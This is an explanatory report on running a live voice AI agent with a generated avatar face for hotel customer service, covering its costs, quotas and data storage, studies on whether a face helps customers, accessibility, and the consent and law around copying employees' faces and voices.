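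Repeating the history would cost more, at 88 cents, if the same ten minutes had 40 short turns instead of 20. The total cost also rises faster than the length of the call, because a 20-minute call at the original pace would have four times the history charge. That call would cost about $5.70 with the avatar.

Leaving the camera on for ten minutes would add about $1.50, mostly because Google would keep charging for old images. Google's separate price list for developers has a camera price equivalent to 0.2 cents a minute for new images, instead of 1.5 cents. It has the same voice prices for Gemini 3.8 Live, but no avatar price. A company should check its first bill before relying on either camera figure.

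Compression can reduce the charge for conversation history, though the saving is small compared with the price of the avatar's face. With a trigger of 5,000 tokens and a target of 2,500, the example call would cost about 24 cents less, but the agent would repeatedly lose everything except the last 100 seconds of speech. The saving isn't worth it if even a few guests have to start again.

The cost per completed request matters more than the cost per call. Gemini 3.8 Live completed 94.6% of simple bookings and orders, so if every call cost $2.40, each completed request would cost $2.54. It completed only 30.1% of complicated requests, so each of those completed would cost almost $8, not including the cost of paying anyone to deal with the failures.

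### Quotas, regions and stored data

Google limits how many sessions a company can run at the same time. For Gemini 3.8 Live, voice and avatar sessions share one quota, which the company can look up in its Google Cloud console. The default limit for the older Gemini 2.5 model is 1,000 sessions per project.

A hotel chain can estimate its needs from its busiest hour. If it gets 600 calls in that hour and each lasts ten minutes, an average of about 100 will be running at once. But calls don't arrive evenly. If they came at random, the chain would turn away about 8% of callers with a quota of 100 concurrent sessions, and fewer than one in 1,000 with a quota of 130. Google checks the quota when a session starts. The developers should test whether a resumed session counts as a new one, because if it does, a guest whose session resumes at a busy time could lose their place.

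Google Cloud also lists a limit of four million tokens per minute, but the section it appears in refers to Gemini 2.0. If this limit applied to avatar video, only ten avatars could speak at once. A company planning a large launch should ask Google to confirm that the limit doesn't apply.

Google prices Gemini 3.8 Live only for "non-global" use, meaning the company deploying the agent chooses where the model runs. The older 2.5 model was available in seven regions in the United States and six in Europe. If the newer model has the same regions, a hotel in Singapore would have to send its guests' speech to another continent. The round trip to California would add at least 0.13 seconds to the model's own delay.

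Session resumption affects privacy because it requires Google to store the guest's text, audio and video and the model's replies for up to 24 hours. The stored data could include a picture of a passport. A hotel whose calls are always short could leave resumption off to avoid this storage, but any call that reached ten minutes would end.

Google encrypts the stored data with its own keys by default. A company can instead use a key it controls, which lets it make the data unreadable by disabling the key. Google Cloud supports this for Live API data in the United States and the European Union, but not in its global region. The company creates the key, gives Google's service permission to use it and links it to the Live API. After that, encryption is automatic and requires no changes to the agent.

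A company that runs the agent also has to replace its model regularly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio on 12 December 2025 and plans to discontinue it on 13 December 2026. If Gemini 3.8 Live lasts about as long, a company that launches in early 2027 will have less than a year before it has to test a successor, which may speak or use tools differently.

### Adding another company's face

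A company can also use Gemini for the conversation and buy the avatar from another vendor, such as LiveAvatar, which belongs to the video company HeyGen. LiveAvatar's *Gemini Live Connector* describes a set-up in which the hotel gives LiveAvatar its Gemini key, which suggests that LiveAvatar connects to Gemini on the hotel's behalf.

The main attraction is the choice of speech model. Google offers its own avatar with Gemini 3.8 Live, but the developer service behind LiveAvatar's connector also includes Extended Thinking, which completes more than twice as many complicated requests. If the connector supports that model, a hotel could have both an avatar and better reasoning. It could also change the speech model later and keep the avatar receptionist its guests recognize.

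The disadvantage is that the hotel depends on a second supplier. It has two bills, and the avatar stops working if either service fails. The guest's speech probably passes through LiveAvatar's servers as well as Google's, so the hotel needs privacy terms with both. The extra step between the voice and the face may also lengthen the delay. Google's promise of 97 languages covers its own avatar, so the hotel would have to check separately how well LiveAvatar's lip movements match Thai or Icelandic speech.

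Developers who want more control can connect the parts themselves. Vision Agents, a programming kit, can add a LiveAvatar face to an agent, but it also requires an account with Stream to carry the video. The hotel could therefore need three suppliers. According to Agora's *LiveAvatar*, the service accepts only 24 kHz audio. Gemini's voice already uses that rate, but a hotel that replaced it with another voice might have to convert the audio.

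Microsoft also sells avatars for live conversation. Its settings and LiveAvatar's give developers more control over the picture than Google's do:

| | Google | Microsoft | LiveAvatar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ready-made avatars | Choice of preset | Choice of character and style | Choice of public avatar |
| Custom avatars | One reference image, with Google's approval | Custom avatar or photo avatar | Two-minute video or one image |
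| Picture settings | Bitrate | Resolution, bitrate and codec | Quality level, which sets the resolution |

Some devices handle one codec, or video compression method, better than another. The style setting in Microsoft's *AvatarConfig interface* can change the avatar's emotional tone or way of speaking. Microsoft sends its video over WebRTC by default, which suits guests on unreliable connections.

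LiveAvatar's *Configuration* describes the quality level in the table. LiveAvatar is testing an API feature that lets developers create an avatar from a single picture. The picture must show one clearly framed person and measure at least 1,080 pixels on its shorter side. Avatars have a resolution of 720 by default, and 1080 requires a Business or Enterprise plan. The higher resolution alone could justify the higher price for a large lobby screen.

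To compare prices, the hotel needs to know which minutes each supplier charges for. Google charges 37 cents for the face for each minute that the avatar speaks. If the avatar speaks for half of the call, the face costs about 19 cents per minute of the call, so a service that charges for the whole call would be cheaper only below that price. For a training avatar that speaks 90% of the time, the break-even price would rise to about 33 cents.

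## Do customers do better when the agent has a face?

A face probably makes little difference to whether customers get what they came for, and experiments with realistic avatars have found no clear gain in satisfaction or trust. In *Talking Surveys* (Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric, 2025), 40 people talked to a realistic video avatar, and 18 said afterwards that they would rather type.

A company might hope for four different things from a face. Take a hotel guest who wants to cancel one night of a booking:

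- **Solving the problem:** the hotel's system cancels the right night.
- **Satisfaction:** the guest gives the conversation a good rating.
- **Trust:** the guest believes the agent about the cancellation fee.
- **Willingness to use it again:** next time, the guest chooses the avatar over typing or queuing at the desk.

Customer satisfaction and a correct result don't always go together. A hotel guest can enjoy the conversation and find out later that the hotel cancelled the wrong night. Researchers mostly measure satisfaction and trust, since it is much easier to run a questionnaire than to check whether the booking was right.

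### Early studies of faces on screens

*A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism* (Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen, 2007) combined 25 studies of computer interfaces with human-like figures. Adding a face explained only about 2.5% of the variation in results, which is equivalent to a difference of about 0.32 standard deviations between two equal-sized groups. With a difference of that size, a random person who used the version with a face would get a better result than a random person who didn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the face had no effect.

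Adding a face to the software improved people's opinions of it, as measured by questionnaires and interviews, more than it improved behavioural measures such as task performance and memory.

Adding a figure also mattered more than animating it realistically. If that remains true, a hotel could get much of the benefit from a still picture beside the chat window, without paying Google for avatar video.

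It may no longer hold. Most on-screen agents of that era were drawings, photographs or simple 3D characters with scripted lines. They couldn't answer unexpected questions, and nobody would have mistaken one for a person on a video call.

### The uncanny valley

Realistic avatars have a problem that drawings mostly avoid. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like a robot more as it becomes more human-like, until the likeness is close but imperfect and they find it cold and eerie. Their liking recovers once they can hardly tell the robot from a person. On a graph, this dip looks like a valley, and Mori thought that movement would make it deeper.

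*A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) combined 247 results from 72 studies. The average uncanny valley effect was 1.01 standard deviations, about three times the effect of adding a face in the older meta-analysis. But many of the researchers deliberately made faces look wrong, and the effect was largest, at 1.46, when they distorted facial features or proportions. Companies that sell avatars try to remove such flaws, so the result doesn't mean that realistic avatars do more harm than good.

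Not all researchers find an uncanny valley. Diel and colleagues cite one study in which people liked figures more as they became more human-like, and two in which people reacted no differently to androids than to humans.

Some researchers have produced the effect with unnatural movement or with a voice that doesn't suit the face. Live avatars are more likely to have these faults than a misplaced eye. An avatar that looks fine to a hotel manager in a still image could therefore unsettle guests once it starts talking.

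Eeriness is also different from distrust, since people might find a virtual receptionist slightly creepy and still believe what it says about checkout time. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review of the uncanny valley's effect on trust, includes three experiments in which 22, 21 and 65 people watched film or computer-generated characters. The researchers measured trust only indirectly, through ratings of how human, eerie and familiar the characters seemed.

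### Text, voice and video compared

Krajcovic and colleagues tested avatars from HeyGen, the company that makes LiveAvatar. They recruited 80 adults in the UK to fill in a questionnaire about their personality or everyday mental slips, such as forgetting names. An agent then asked follow-up questions. Half the participants talked to a video avatar and half typed to a chatbot. Both agents used the same language model.

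| Measure | Text chatbot | Video avatar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average words per answer | 14.3 | 29.3 |
| Time spent typing or speaking an answer | 22.0 s | 15.3 s |
| Clarity of answers (0–2) | 1.98 | 1.84 |
| Rating of the experience with the agent (1–5) | 4.40 | 4.12 |
| How natural the conversation felt (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.67 |
| Participants who preferred to stay with it | 35 of 40 | 13 of 40 |

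The avatar group gave much longer answers in less time, but this may have had nothing to do with the face. Speaking is faster than typing, and the experiment had no voice-only group. The avatar's lower ratings could easily be due to chance.

The preferences are more informative, though not quite as lopsided as they look, because the chatbot users hadn't tried the avatar and may have just preferred what they knew. Among the avatar users, 18 wanted to switch to text and nine had no preference. Those who liked the avatar found it quicker or more personal. Those who preferred text wanted to reread the questions or answer at their own pace, and one was anxious about speaking.

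Participants also complained about long pauses and a head that nodded in a loop. One wrote that "if I avoided looking at the screen, the conversation felt fairly natural". The researchers chose HeyGen in November 2024, and a newer avatar with shorter pauses might have done better.

*Future You* (2025) describes an experiment in which 92 Americans talked with an AI agent for seven to ten minutes. In three of the four groups, the agent played an older version of the participant, based on their life story and an artificially aged photo. One of these groups typed, one heard a clone of their own voice, and one saw the aged photo speak with that voice. The fourth group talked to a neutral voice that didn't play their older self. The same language model, Claude 4, wrote the replies for all four groups.

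The groups showed no significant differences in trust, engagement or how persuasive they found the agent. Text scored 5.71 for realism, voice 5.55 and the moving avatar 5.41, but chance could easily explain those differences too. The text and voice groups saw a still portrait, so the experiment mainly tested whether animating a face helps. It also used the face people know best. A guest would be less likely to notice a small error in the face of a receptionist they had never met.

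A company that already has Gemini 3.8 Live needs a comparison between a voice with a face and the same voice without one. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) makes this comparison for agents that offer emotional support. On a ten-point scale, participants rated the voice alone higher than the voice with a virtual human for both trust (7.5 versus 7.05) and effectiveness (8.15 versus 7.2). These results don't suggest that the face helped, but they are only weak evidence that it did harm, because they are plain averages and ratings varied a lot between people.

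A large improvement would probably have shown up in these experiments, but all of them are too small to rule out a modest one. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.32 standard deviations requires more than 150 people in each group. Krajcovic and colleagues had 40 and planned to detect an effect about twice that size. *Future You* had 23.

### Does a face help solve the problem?

None of the three experiments involved a problem with a right answer, such as a wrong bill or a lost booking. The more relevant claims come from industry and are much more positive.

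Fierce Network's *AI avatars are the face of emerging telcos* reports on a panel at a conference held by Nvidia, which sells the chips that many avatars run on. Alan Dennis, a professor at Indiana University, said customers are 10–20 percentage points more satisfied with a digital human than with a text chatbot. He also said they swear at it less, forgive its small mistakes more readily and are more likely to buy from it. The article doesn't name the studies behind these claims. As in Krajcovic and colleagues' experiment, the comparison is with text, so it can't separate the effect of the face from that of the voice.

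On the same panel, Anthony Goonetilleke of Amdocs, which makes software for telecom companies, reported double-digit improvements from digital humans in production trials. The trials measured call length, how often the first call solved the problem, and whether customers would recommend the company. These are the right measures, but Amdocs provides avatars, and Fierce Network doesn't report how many customers took part or what the digital humans replaced. If they replaced an old menu-driven chatbot, most of the improvement could have come from the language model.

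The type of agent may also affect customers' behaviour less than it affects their ratings. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) combined 943 results from studies that compared human staff with robots, chatbots or algorithms. Customers had worse opinions of chatbots than of human staff (a correlation of −0.24). For behaviour towards the company, such as buying, the correlation was only −0.06 and not statistically significant. There were only seven results on behaviour, so a real difference could have gone undetected. Still, the pattern fits the 2007 finding that faces affected ratings more than performance.

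Researchers could isolate the effect of a face by keeping everything else the same. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) presents software that animates an avatar using the audio from a commercial voice AI. Researchers can show or hide the avatar without changing the voice or replies, so any average difference between randomly assigned groups should come from the avatar. The paper also warns against assuming that a more human-like agent has more effect. It cites a four-week randomized trial in which talking to an AI by voice instead of text made no significant difference to loneliness or how much people socialized.

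A hotel chain could run the same kind of test on real calls. If the agent solves 70% of requests without a face, the chain would need about 3,500 calls in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 73%. That is practical for a large company. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an online experiment in which over 21,000 consumers received either an AI avatar video, a personalized picture or a generic video. Those were advertisements, so the experiment didn't test whether an avatar helps solve customers' requests.

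### Why angry customers may prefer a plain bot

Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) found in *Blame the Bot* that giving a chatbot human features can backfire with angry customers. In one experiment, 201 people imagined that a new camera had arrived broken shortly before a trip. For some, the story also included delays and a frustrating call to customer service. Each participant then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", who had a picture and wrote in the first person. The chat was otherwise the same and ended without a clear solution.

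The researchers also ran a version with a sad story. These are the average ratings out of five stars:

| Story | Plain bot | "Jamie" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Sad | 1.90 | 2.53 |

The differences for angry and sad customers were statistically significant, but the one for neutral customers wasn't. A company that looked only at its average rating could miss the drop among angry customers. Crolic and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 20% of call-centre conversations involve hostile, angry customers. If 20% of customers were angry and the rest neutral, Jamie would raise the average rating by about 0.13 stars, even though angry customers would give lower ratings. If the small gain among neutral customers was due to chance, the average would instead fall by 0.10 stars.

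Crolic and colleagues attribute the penalty to raised expectations. In another experiment, they asked people before the chat how much they expected the bot to do for them, and afterwards how much it had done. On a seven-point scale, people's expectations of Jamie averaged 5.50 and their ratings afterwards averaged 3.88, compared with 4.94 and 4.09 for the plain bot. Both bots did the same job, but Jamie fell short of expectations by almost twice as much. Angry and neutral customers were similarly disappointed, but the angry ones were more inclined to punish the company for it and were less willing to buy the camera after chatting with Jamie.

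The evidence for that last step is weaker. Raised expectations helped explain the drop in purchase intentions among angry customers and not among neutral ones, but the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant.

Crolic and colleagues also had data from 461,689 customer chats with a phone company's bot. Every customer had the same bot, with a cartoon portrait and a human name, so the researchers used mentions of its name as a sign that a customer was treating it like a person. Among customers who used angry words, those who treated it more like a person gave lower ratings. There was no such link among customers who weren't angry. This supports the experiments, but few customers used the name, and only 7.5% of the chats had a rating.

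### Would a better agent escape the penalty?

A bot that meets the raised expectations shouldn't disappoint customers. Crolic and colleagues tested this with 419 people, who all read the angry story. When the bot left the problem unresolved, participants rated the company 5.06 out of 7 with the plain bot, 4.69 with a bot that had only a name and human wording, and 4.28 with one that also had a picture. When the bot solved the problem, the three ratings didn't differ significantly. The statistical interaction between the bot's design and whether it solved the problem was only marginally significant, so this evidence is promising but not conclusive.

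Gemini 3.8 Live is far more capable than the bots in these experiments, which relied mostly on drop-down menus. It completes nearly all simple requests, so most customers who make one would have no reason to feel let down. But it fails at most complicated requests, and customers who arrive angry have often already tried the simple options. The avatar would then raise expectations for the calls the agent is most likely to fail. Dennis similarly advises that a highly realistic figure needs matching intelligence.

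In the experiment, the bot's face lowered angry customers' opinion of the company unless their problem was solved. When it was solved, the face made no difference to their opinion.

A company could also lower customers' expectations. Crolic and colleagues had Jamie warn some customers that it was just a bot and not to get their hopes too high. Those customers expected no more from Jamie than from the plain bot, and the penalty faded. People in the earlier experiment were already fairly sure they were talking to a bot, so the warning probably didn't work by revealing that Jamie was a machine.

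Gelbrich and colleagues found a more general pattern by having people rate how human each agent looked on a nine-point scale. For each extra point, chatbots did slightly worse compared with human staff, by 0.045 on roughly the same scale as a correlation. Having a name helped by 0.189, so looking about four points more human would cancel that benefit. A more human appearance helped robots, however.

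That suggests a friendly voice called Jamie, with no face, might be a better choice than Jamie on video. But the studies end in June 2023, and most of the chatbots used text. Only about 30% of the studies involved real interactions, and the rest used imagined scenarios. The result also comes from comparing separate studies, which may have differed in more than the agent's appearance.

A company's choice of face probably doesn't matter much. Dennis says Americans preferred female digital humans who looked to be in their mid-30s and of their own race, but getting the age, race and gender they preferred didn't affect their satisfaction, trust or willingness to use the agent. Amdocs, by contrast, says letting people customize the figure increased their trust. Both could be right if people value having a choice more than the face they end up with.

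### Does a face make wrong answers more convincing?

The most worrying effect in customer service would be that a face makes customers more inclined to believe wrong answers. If an avatar gives a guest the wrong cancellation deadline and its kind face makes the guest more inclined to believe it, the company has paid extra for a feature that makes the mistake more expensive. No published experiment appears to have tested this by giving people the same wrong answers with and without a generated face.

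The closest evidence is mildly reassuring. In *Future You*, people found the moving avatar no more persuasive than text or voice. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports a test of two other humanlike features in a text assistant, a warm tone and references to the user's situation. The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Neither feature detectably changed how much people relied on the assistant's advice, although the task was fictional and a wrong decision had no consequences for them. Some earlier research found that warmth made people accept AI answers mainly when they were unsure, as people contacting customer service often are.

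An agent's record of correct answers may put customers at more risk than its friendly face. In one conversation in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI adviser gives correct help four times and then talks the participant out of a correct answer. A hotel agent could easily answer a guest's questions about breakfast, parking, the pool and the wi-fi correctly, then give the wrong cancellation deadline, and the guest would have good reason to believe it.

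The experiments in that paper would be easy to adapt for avatars. People had five conversations with an adviser that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. Some learned after each conversation whether their answer was correct, and others never did. Researchers could add a face for half the participants and measure how often each group accepts bad advice. The version without feedback would be more realistic for a hotel, because a guest may not discover the mistake until the charge appears on their card.

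Dennis claims that people forgive a digital human's small errors, but this tolerance could harm customers as well as help. It helps when the agent mispronounces a name, but a customer who doesn't correct a wrong date may have problems later. Dennis says the tolerance doesn't extend to hallucinations, where the agent makes something up, but customers can only object to the hallucinations they notice.

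### Do people tell an avatar more?

People say more to an avatar than they type to a chatbot, but they don't necessarily reveal more about sensitive matters. In Krajcovic and colleagues' experiment, 17% of answers to the avatar contained more than two personal details, compared with 6% for the chatbot. The average number of details was 1.68 for the avatar and 1.32 for the chatbot, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Some of that difference probably came from people speaking rather than typing, since spoken answers tend to be longer and have more room for personal details.

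Human-like agents may do worse with sensitive subjects. Krajcovic and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by Zhu and Broadbent in which such agents encouraged people to talk about themselves but discouraged them from sharing sensitive health information. Zhu and Broadbent asked about topics such as tobacco use and sexual behaviour. Most of their participants were students, and their agents were 3D characters that asked scripted questions.

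Gelbrich and colleagues found that chatbots compared much more favorably with human staff in embarrassing situations, such as buying an antifungal treatment. Their explanation is that people don't expect a machine to judge them. A realistic face could undo some of that advantage. A hotel guest might find it easier to type a message about a wet mattress or a declined credit card than to explain it to an attentive-looking avatar.

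Longer answers can help the agent work out what went wrong with an order, but they can also leave the company storing personal information it never needed, such as the illness behind a cancelled trip. The agent could reduce this risk by asking narrow questions, such as "Which night would you like to cancel?" instead of "What happened?"

### Who gains and who loses?

People who lip-read could gain the most from a face, if its lip movements match the speech. In a 1954 experiment, William Sumby and Irwin Pollack showed that people understand more words in noise when they can see the speaker's face, so a face could also help guests with normal hearing in a loud lobby. Inaccurate lip movements could be worse for a lip-reader than a blank screen because they would suggest the wrong words. Lip-readers would still want captions even if the movements were perfect, because "pat" and "bat" look the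 same on the lips.

Captions may also help everyone else. In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025), participants watched a video of a patient asking a medical avatar questions. The avatar was powered by a language model. Of the interface features, the written answer at the bottom of the screen contributed most to participants' trust. The paper suggests that the audio may not always have been clear. Transcripts from Google's API cost very little, so a hotel would have little reason to omit captions. It should check that they appear quickly enough and show names and dates correctly.

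Deaf people who sign gain much less. Gemini 3.8 Live can't follow signing, and nothing in Google's announcement suggests the avatar can sign back. Speech software often misunderstands how some deaf people speak, so they need to be able to type, which the Live API allows.

The face doesn't help blind customers, and the avatar's voice may overlap with their screen reader, the software that reads a web page aloud. A button to pause the agent would help if they can reach it from the keyboard.

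An avatar is also a burden on a slow or expensive connection. Five minutes of avatar speech can use about 56 megabytes, compared with 1.2 megabytes for audio compressed to 32,000 bits per second. A traveller paying for roaming data could spend more on the avatar than the call is worth.

Some people don't want to talk to a face. They may be anxious about speaking, or be on a train where they can't read out a booking number. The agent may cut in when a person who stammers pauses, as the HeyGen avatar did with one participant who hadn't finished speaking. Others find a moving figure distracting. The international guidelines for accessible websites, WCAG, require a way to pause, stop or hide movement that starts by itself, lasts more than five seconds and appears beside other content.

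People who find reading or typing hard may do better with speech, but they don't need a face for that. The fairest arrangement is to offer text, voice and video from the start and let customers switch without having to repeat themselves. This would also save money, because the company would pay for the avatar only when a customer wanted it.

### Do customers want AI support at all?

In December 2023, the research company Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers, and 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. The survey is three years old, and most respondents were probably thinking of agents much worse than Gemini 3.8 Live.

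People who have used AI support are less negative, though not enthusiastic. In October 2025, the software company Qualtrics published a survey of more than 20,000 consumers. Most of those who had used AI for customer service got some benefit from it, but nearly one in five reported none, almost four times the rate for AI use in general.

Experiments with avatars may overstate customers' enthusiasm for them. In Krajcovic and colleagues' sample, all 80 participants had agreed to take part in an online study, and 56 felt positive about AI while nine felt negative. A guest with a lost suitcase hasn't volunteered to try an avatar and may be less receptive. If that guest's main worry is never reaching a human, a visible "talk to a person" button will probably do more to win them over than a better face.

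## Whose face and voice may an avatar use?

A company can give an avatar a real person's face and voice if that person has agreed, but Google leaves it mostly to the company to get that agreement. Google restricts custom avatars to businesses it has approved. Beyond that, the person's protection depends on their contract with the company and on local laws, which vary widely.

### One photo and 20 seconds of speech

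A custom avatar starts from a single reference image, so the software has to generate whatever the image doesn't show. An avatar that looks like an employee may therefore not have that employee's smile.

This is convenient for a hotel, because the employee spends a few minutes in front of a camera instead of a day in a studio. But it also means the employee doesn't have to take part, since the "meet our team" page of the hotel's website may already have a good enough photo. If the software needed two minutes of video of someone turning their head and talking, the hotel would usually have to ask them.

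Copying a voice is almost as easy. Google Cloud asks for a recording of 10 to 20 seconds, so a voicemail greeting or a clip from a conference talk could be long enough. The hotel's software sends the recording at the start of each session, and the developers don't have to upload or train anything in advance.

As optional tips for better quality, Google Cloud recommends reading one of two scripts, about rainbows or about a golden key in an old book, and smiling slightly to make the voice sound warmer.

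A hotel can use the copied voice with either a custom avatar or a preset one, so it should ask the employee separately about using their face and their voice. It should also ask which languages the voice may be used in. Google Cloud's voice guide now lists 79 languages and regional varieties for Gemini 3.8 Live, still fewer than the 97 advertised. If copied voices work in all of them, an avatar could greet guests in Tamil with the voice of an employee who speaks only English and can't check whether the greeting is polite.

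### What does Google check?

It is unclear whether Google's approval process covers each face or only the company. If it covers only the company, an approved hotel chain could swap in another employee's photo without Google asking whether that person had agreed.

Google's overview lists example uses that include brand representatives made from "authorized employee likenesses" or from paid talent who have signed releases. These examples show what Google expects of companies, but not whether Google reviews the releases.

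Google Cloud's instructions for copying a voice include no consent step. Chirp 3, Google's separate voice-cloning service, did require a second recording in which the speaker says they own the voice and consent to its use. Microsoft similarly requires a recorded statement from the person behind a custom avatar. A company would struggle to get such a recording from someone who didn't know about the project, though a good voice clone could now fake it.

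Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bans fraud, and it bans impersonating a living or dead person "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". A hotel that used a former employee's face but clearly labelled the avatar as AI might not break the impersonation rule. However, Google also lists using someone's image without their consent among the privacy violations it looks for with automated systems and human review.

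Google's server may stop a response that shows a celebrity, but it is much harder to detect that a receptionist hasn't signed a consent form, because nothing in the photo would show it.

Google's master agreement for public-sector cloud customers makes the customer responsible for any consents and notices, and its ordinary cloud terms have a similar clause. So if an employee complains that they never agreed, the hotel will have trouble arguing that Google should have caught the problem.

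The employee may not get much help from Google either. Google has a complaint process for people whose likeness someone has generated without their explicit consent, but it is meant for images and videos made with tools such as the consumer Gemini app. Complainants must be adults with a personal Google account, in a region where Google can verify them with a selfie. A receptionist whose face appears in a live stream on a hotel's website would probably have to complain to the hotel or go to court.

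### The consumer app is stricter

In the consumer Gemini app, people can make an avatar only of themselves. Google requires the account owner to record their own face and voice, with no other faces or voices in the background.

During the recording, the user slowly turns their head and reads out random numbers, according to FeedBagel's *Google rolls out Gemini Avatar feature*. Old footage, such as a video of someone's conference talk, is hard to use because it is unlikely to contain the right numbers in the right order, though a live deepfake might still get through.

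Google could ask for the same kind of recording from the person a company's custom avatar is based on. That would prove the person took part, although an employee might do so only because their manager told them to. It would also rule out some legitimate uses, such as an invented brand character or a historical figure at a museum.

Google doesn't offer the consumer avatar in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Google doesn't explain why on its help page, but these places all have strict data-protection laws.

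### US law

The United States has no general federal law that lets people control digital copies of their face and voice. Several states have their own rules:

| State | Rule | What it means for a hotel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | A company needs consent before it knowingly uses a person's voice or likeness to advertise or sell. | Damages are at least $750, and the person can also claim the profits. |
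| California | A contract term that lets a digital replica do work the person would have done in person is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the uses reasonably specifically and the person had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. | "Any use, forever" is a poor way to describe a virtual receptionist. |
| New York | A company needs written consent before it uses a person's likeness or voice for advertising or trade. | A spoken "sure, go ahead" isn't enough. |
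| Tennessee | The ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people's voices, including simulated ones. | A copied voice counts even if the avatar never plays the original recording. |
| Illinois | A company needs a written release before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. | The hotel may also have to destroy the data within three years of its last contact with the person. |

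The second California rule took effect in 2025, and New York and Illinois have similar ones. The California rule fits a receptionist's avatar well because the avatar does the work the receptionist would otherwise do at the desk.

The first California rule is less clear. An avatar that offers room upgrades is selling something, but one that only gives directions to the lift may not be. California courts also recognize a broader right that doesn't depend on advertising or sales, so the hotel shouldn't rely on that distinction. The Illinois law excludes photographs, but whether animating one involves scanning the face is open to dispute.

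Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sued the AI voice company Lovo in New York, alleging that it sold clones of their voices under other names. They had recorded scripts for clients they found through the freelance website Fiverr. Lehrman was paid $1,200 and Sage $400. They said the clients had promised to use the recordings only for limited purposes such as research. In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their trademark and copyright claims but let their claims under New York's likeness law go ahead. The ruling suggests that a state likeness law can be more useful than copyright to someone whose voice has been cloned, though it didn't decide whether Lovo was liable.

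The NO FAKES bill would create a national right over realistic digital replicas. Under the version introduced in April 2025, an adult could license a replica for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document that describes the intended uses. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### European law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a recognizable photo or voice recording is personal data, so a hotel needs a legal basis for using it. Stricter rules cover biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. Animating a face doesn't require identifying the person, so the stricter rules may not apply to a custom avatar, but the ordinary ones do.

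An employer can't easily rely on consent as the legal basis for using an employee's face or voice, because the employee may be afraid to refuse. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers employees' consent valid only in exceptional cases. In one of its examples of valid consent, a film crew is working in part of an office, and employees who don't want to be filmed get equivalent desks elsewhere. A hotel could likewise ask for volunteers and make sure that refusing doesn't affect anyone's shifts. The hotel could easily show that it didn't need any particular employee, since Google offers preset avatars.

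An employee can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The hotel must then stop using the employee's face or voice, although its earlier use remains lawful.

A paid modelling contract could give the hotel more certainty than consent, because the person can't necessarily end it by changing their mind. But the hotel would have to show that using the person's data was necessary for that contract. That would be easier to show for a separate agreement with its own fee than for a clause in a receptionist's employment contract.

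Denmark's government has proposed going further by adding deepfake protection to copyright law. Its 2025 draft would let people object if someone shared a realistic digital imitation of their face or voice without consent, and the protection would last for 50 years after their death. The draft exempts satire and parody. The planned start date was 31 March 2026, but companies with Danish staff or customers should check whether parliament has passed the law and in what form.

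### The receptionist who resigns

Suppose Ana, a hotel receptionist, lets her employer make an avatar with her face and voice. A year later she takes a job at the hotel across the street. Her former employer could still be using the avatar, so a guest who switches hotels might be served by both the avatar and Ana on the same day.

**Who owns the avatar?** No one owns all of it. The hotel may own the copyright in the photo, especially if an employee took it as part of their job. Google's cloud terms don't give Google ownership of what the model generates. But Ana has rights over the use of her face and voice, so the hotel may have no right to show the avatar to a guest even if it owns every file.

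**Can Ana withdraw her consent?** In the US, this depends mainly on what she signed. If she licensed her likeness for three years and the licence doesn't mention her job, the hotel can probably keep using it after she leaves. If she only said yes in an email, she and the hotel could end up in a legal dispute over what she meant. In the EU, she can withdraw if the hotel relied on her consent.

Germany's Federal Labour Court considered a similar case in 2015. An employee had agreed in writing to appear in his company's promotional film, and after leaving he asked the company to take it down. The court held that his consent didn't automatically end with his job and that he needed a plausible reason to withdraw it. However, that ruling predates the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Ana's case for withdrawal looks much stronger, because the man appeared only briefly in a film that never changed,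 whereas her avatar would be the main feature and would say new things every day.

Removing the avatar should be technically easy. The hotel's software supplies the voice sample for each session, so the hotel can delete the sample and switch to a preset voice. It can also replace the face with a preset avatar. Recordings of old calls are harder to delete, because the hotel may need them for disputes with guests. In Google's consumer app, too, deleting an avatar doesn't delete videos that the user has already made and published.

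US law sets no standard rate for using an employee's face in an avatar. Performers' unions have negotiated over this for longer than hotels have, so their agreements are a useful starting point for deciding what a hotel should pay an employee.

### What actors have negotiated

SAG-AFTRA, the main US union for screen actors, distinguished two kinds of digital replica in its 2023 film and television agreement. Studios make one kind with the actor's participation, for example by scanning them on set, and the other from existing material. Both generally require consent to a reasonably specific description of the use. When actors participate, the time they spend being scanned counts as work, and the studio generally pays them for the days they would have needed to perform the scenes in person.

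That formula would be expensive for a hotel. If Ana earned $20 an hour, ten minutes of her time would be worth $3.33, more than the $2.40 a whole ten-minute call costs with Google. The hotel would save little by using the avatar and would probably choose a preset face instead.

A fee per call might be easier to agree on. At two cents a call, 100,000 calls would earn Ana $2,000. A flat fee would be simpler, but it could look unfair if the hotel chain later put her avatar in 400 lobbies. She could ask for a limit on the number of hotels.

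The union's 2025 video game agreement also lets performers suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike. Hotel staff might want the same right, because without it a hotel could use a striking receptionist's avatar to check in guests.

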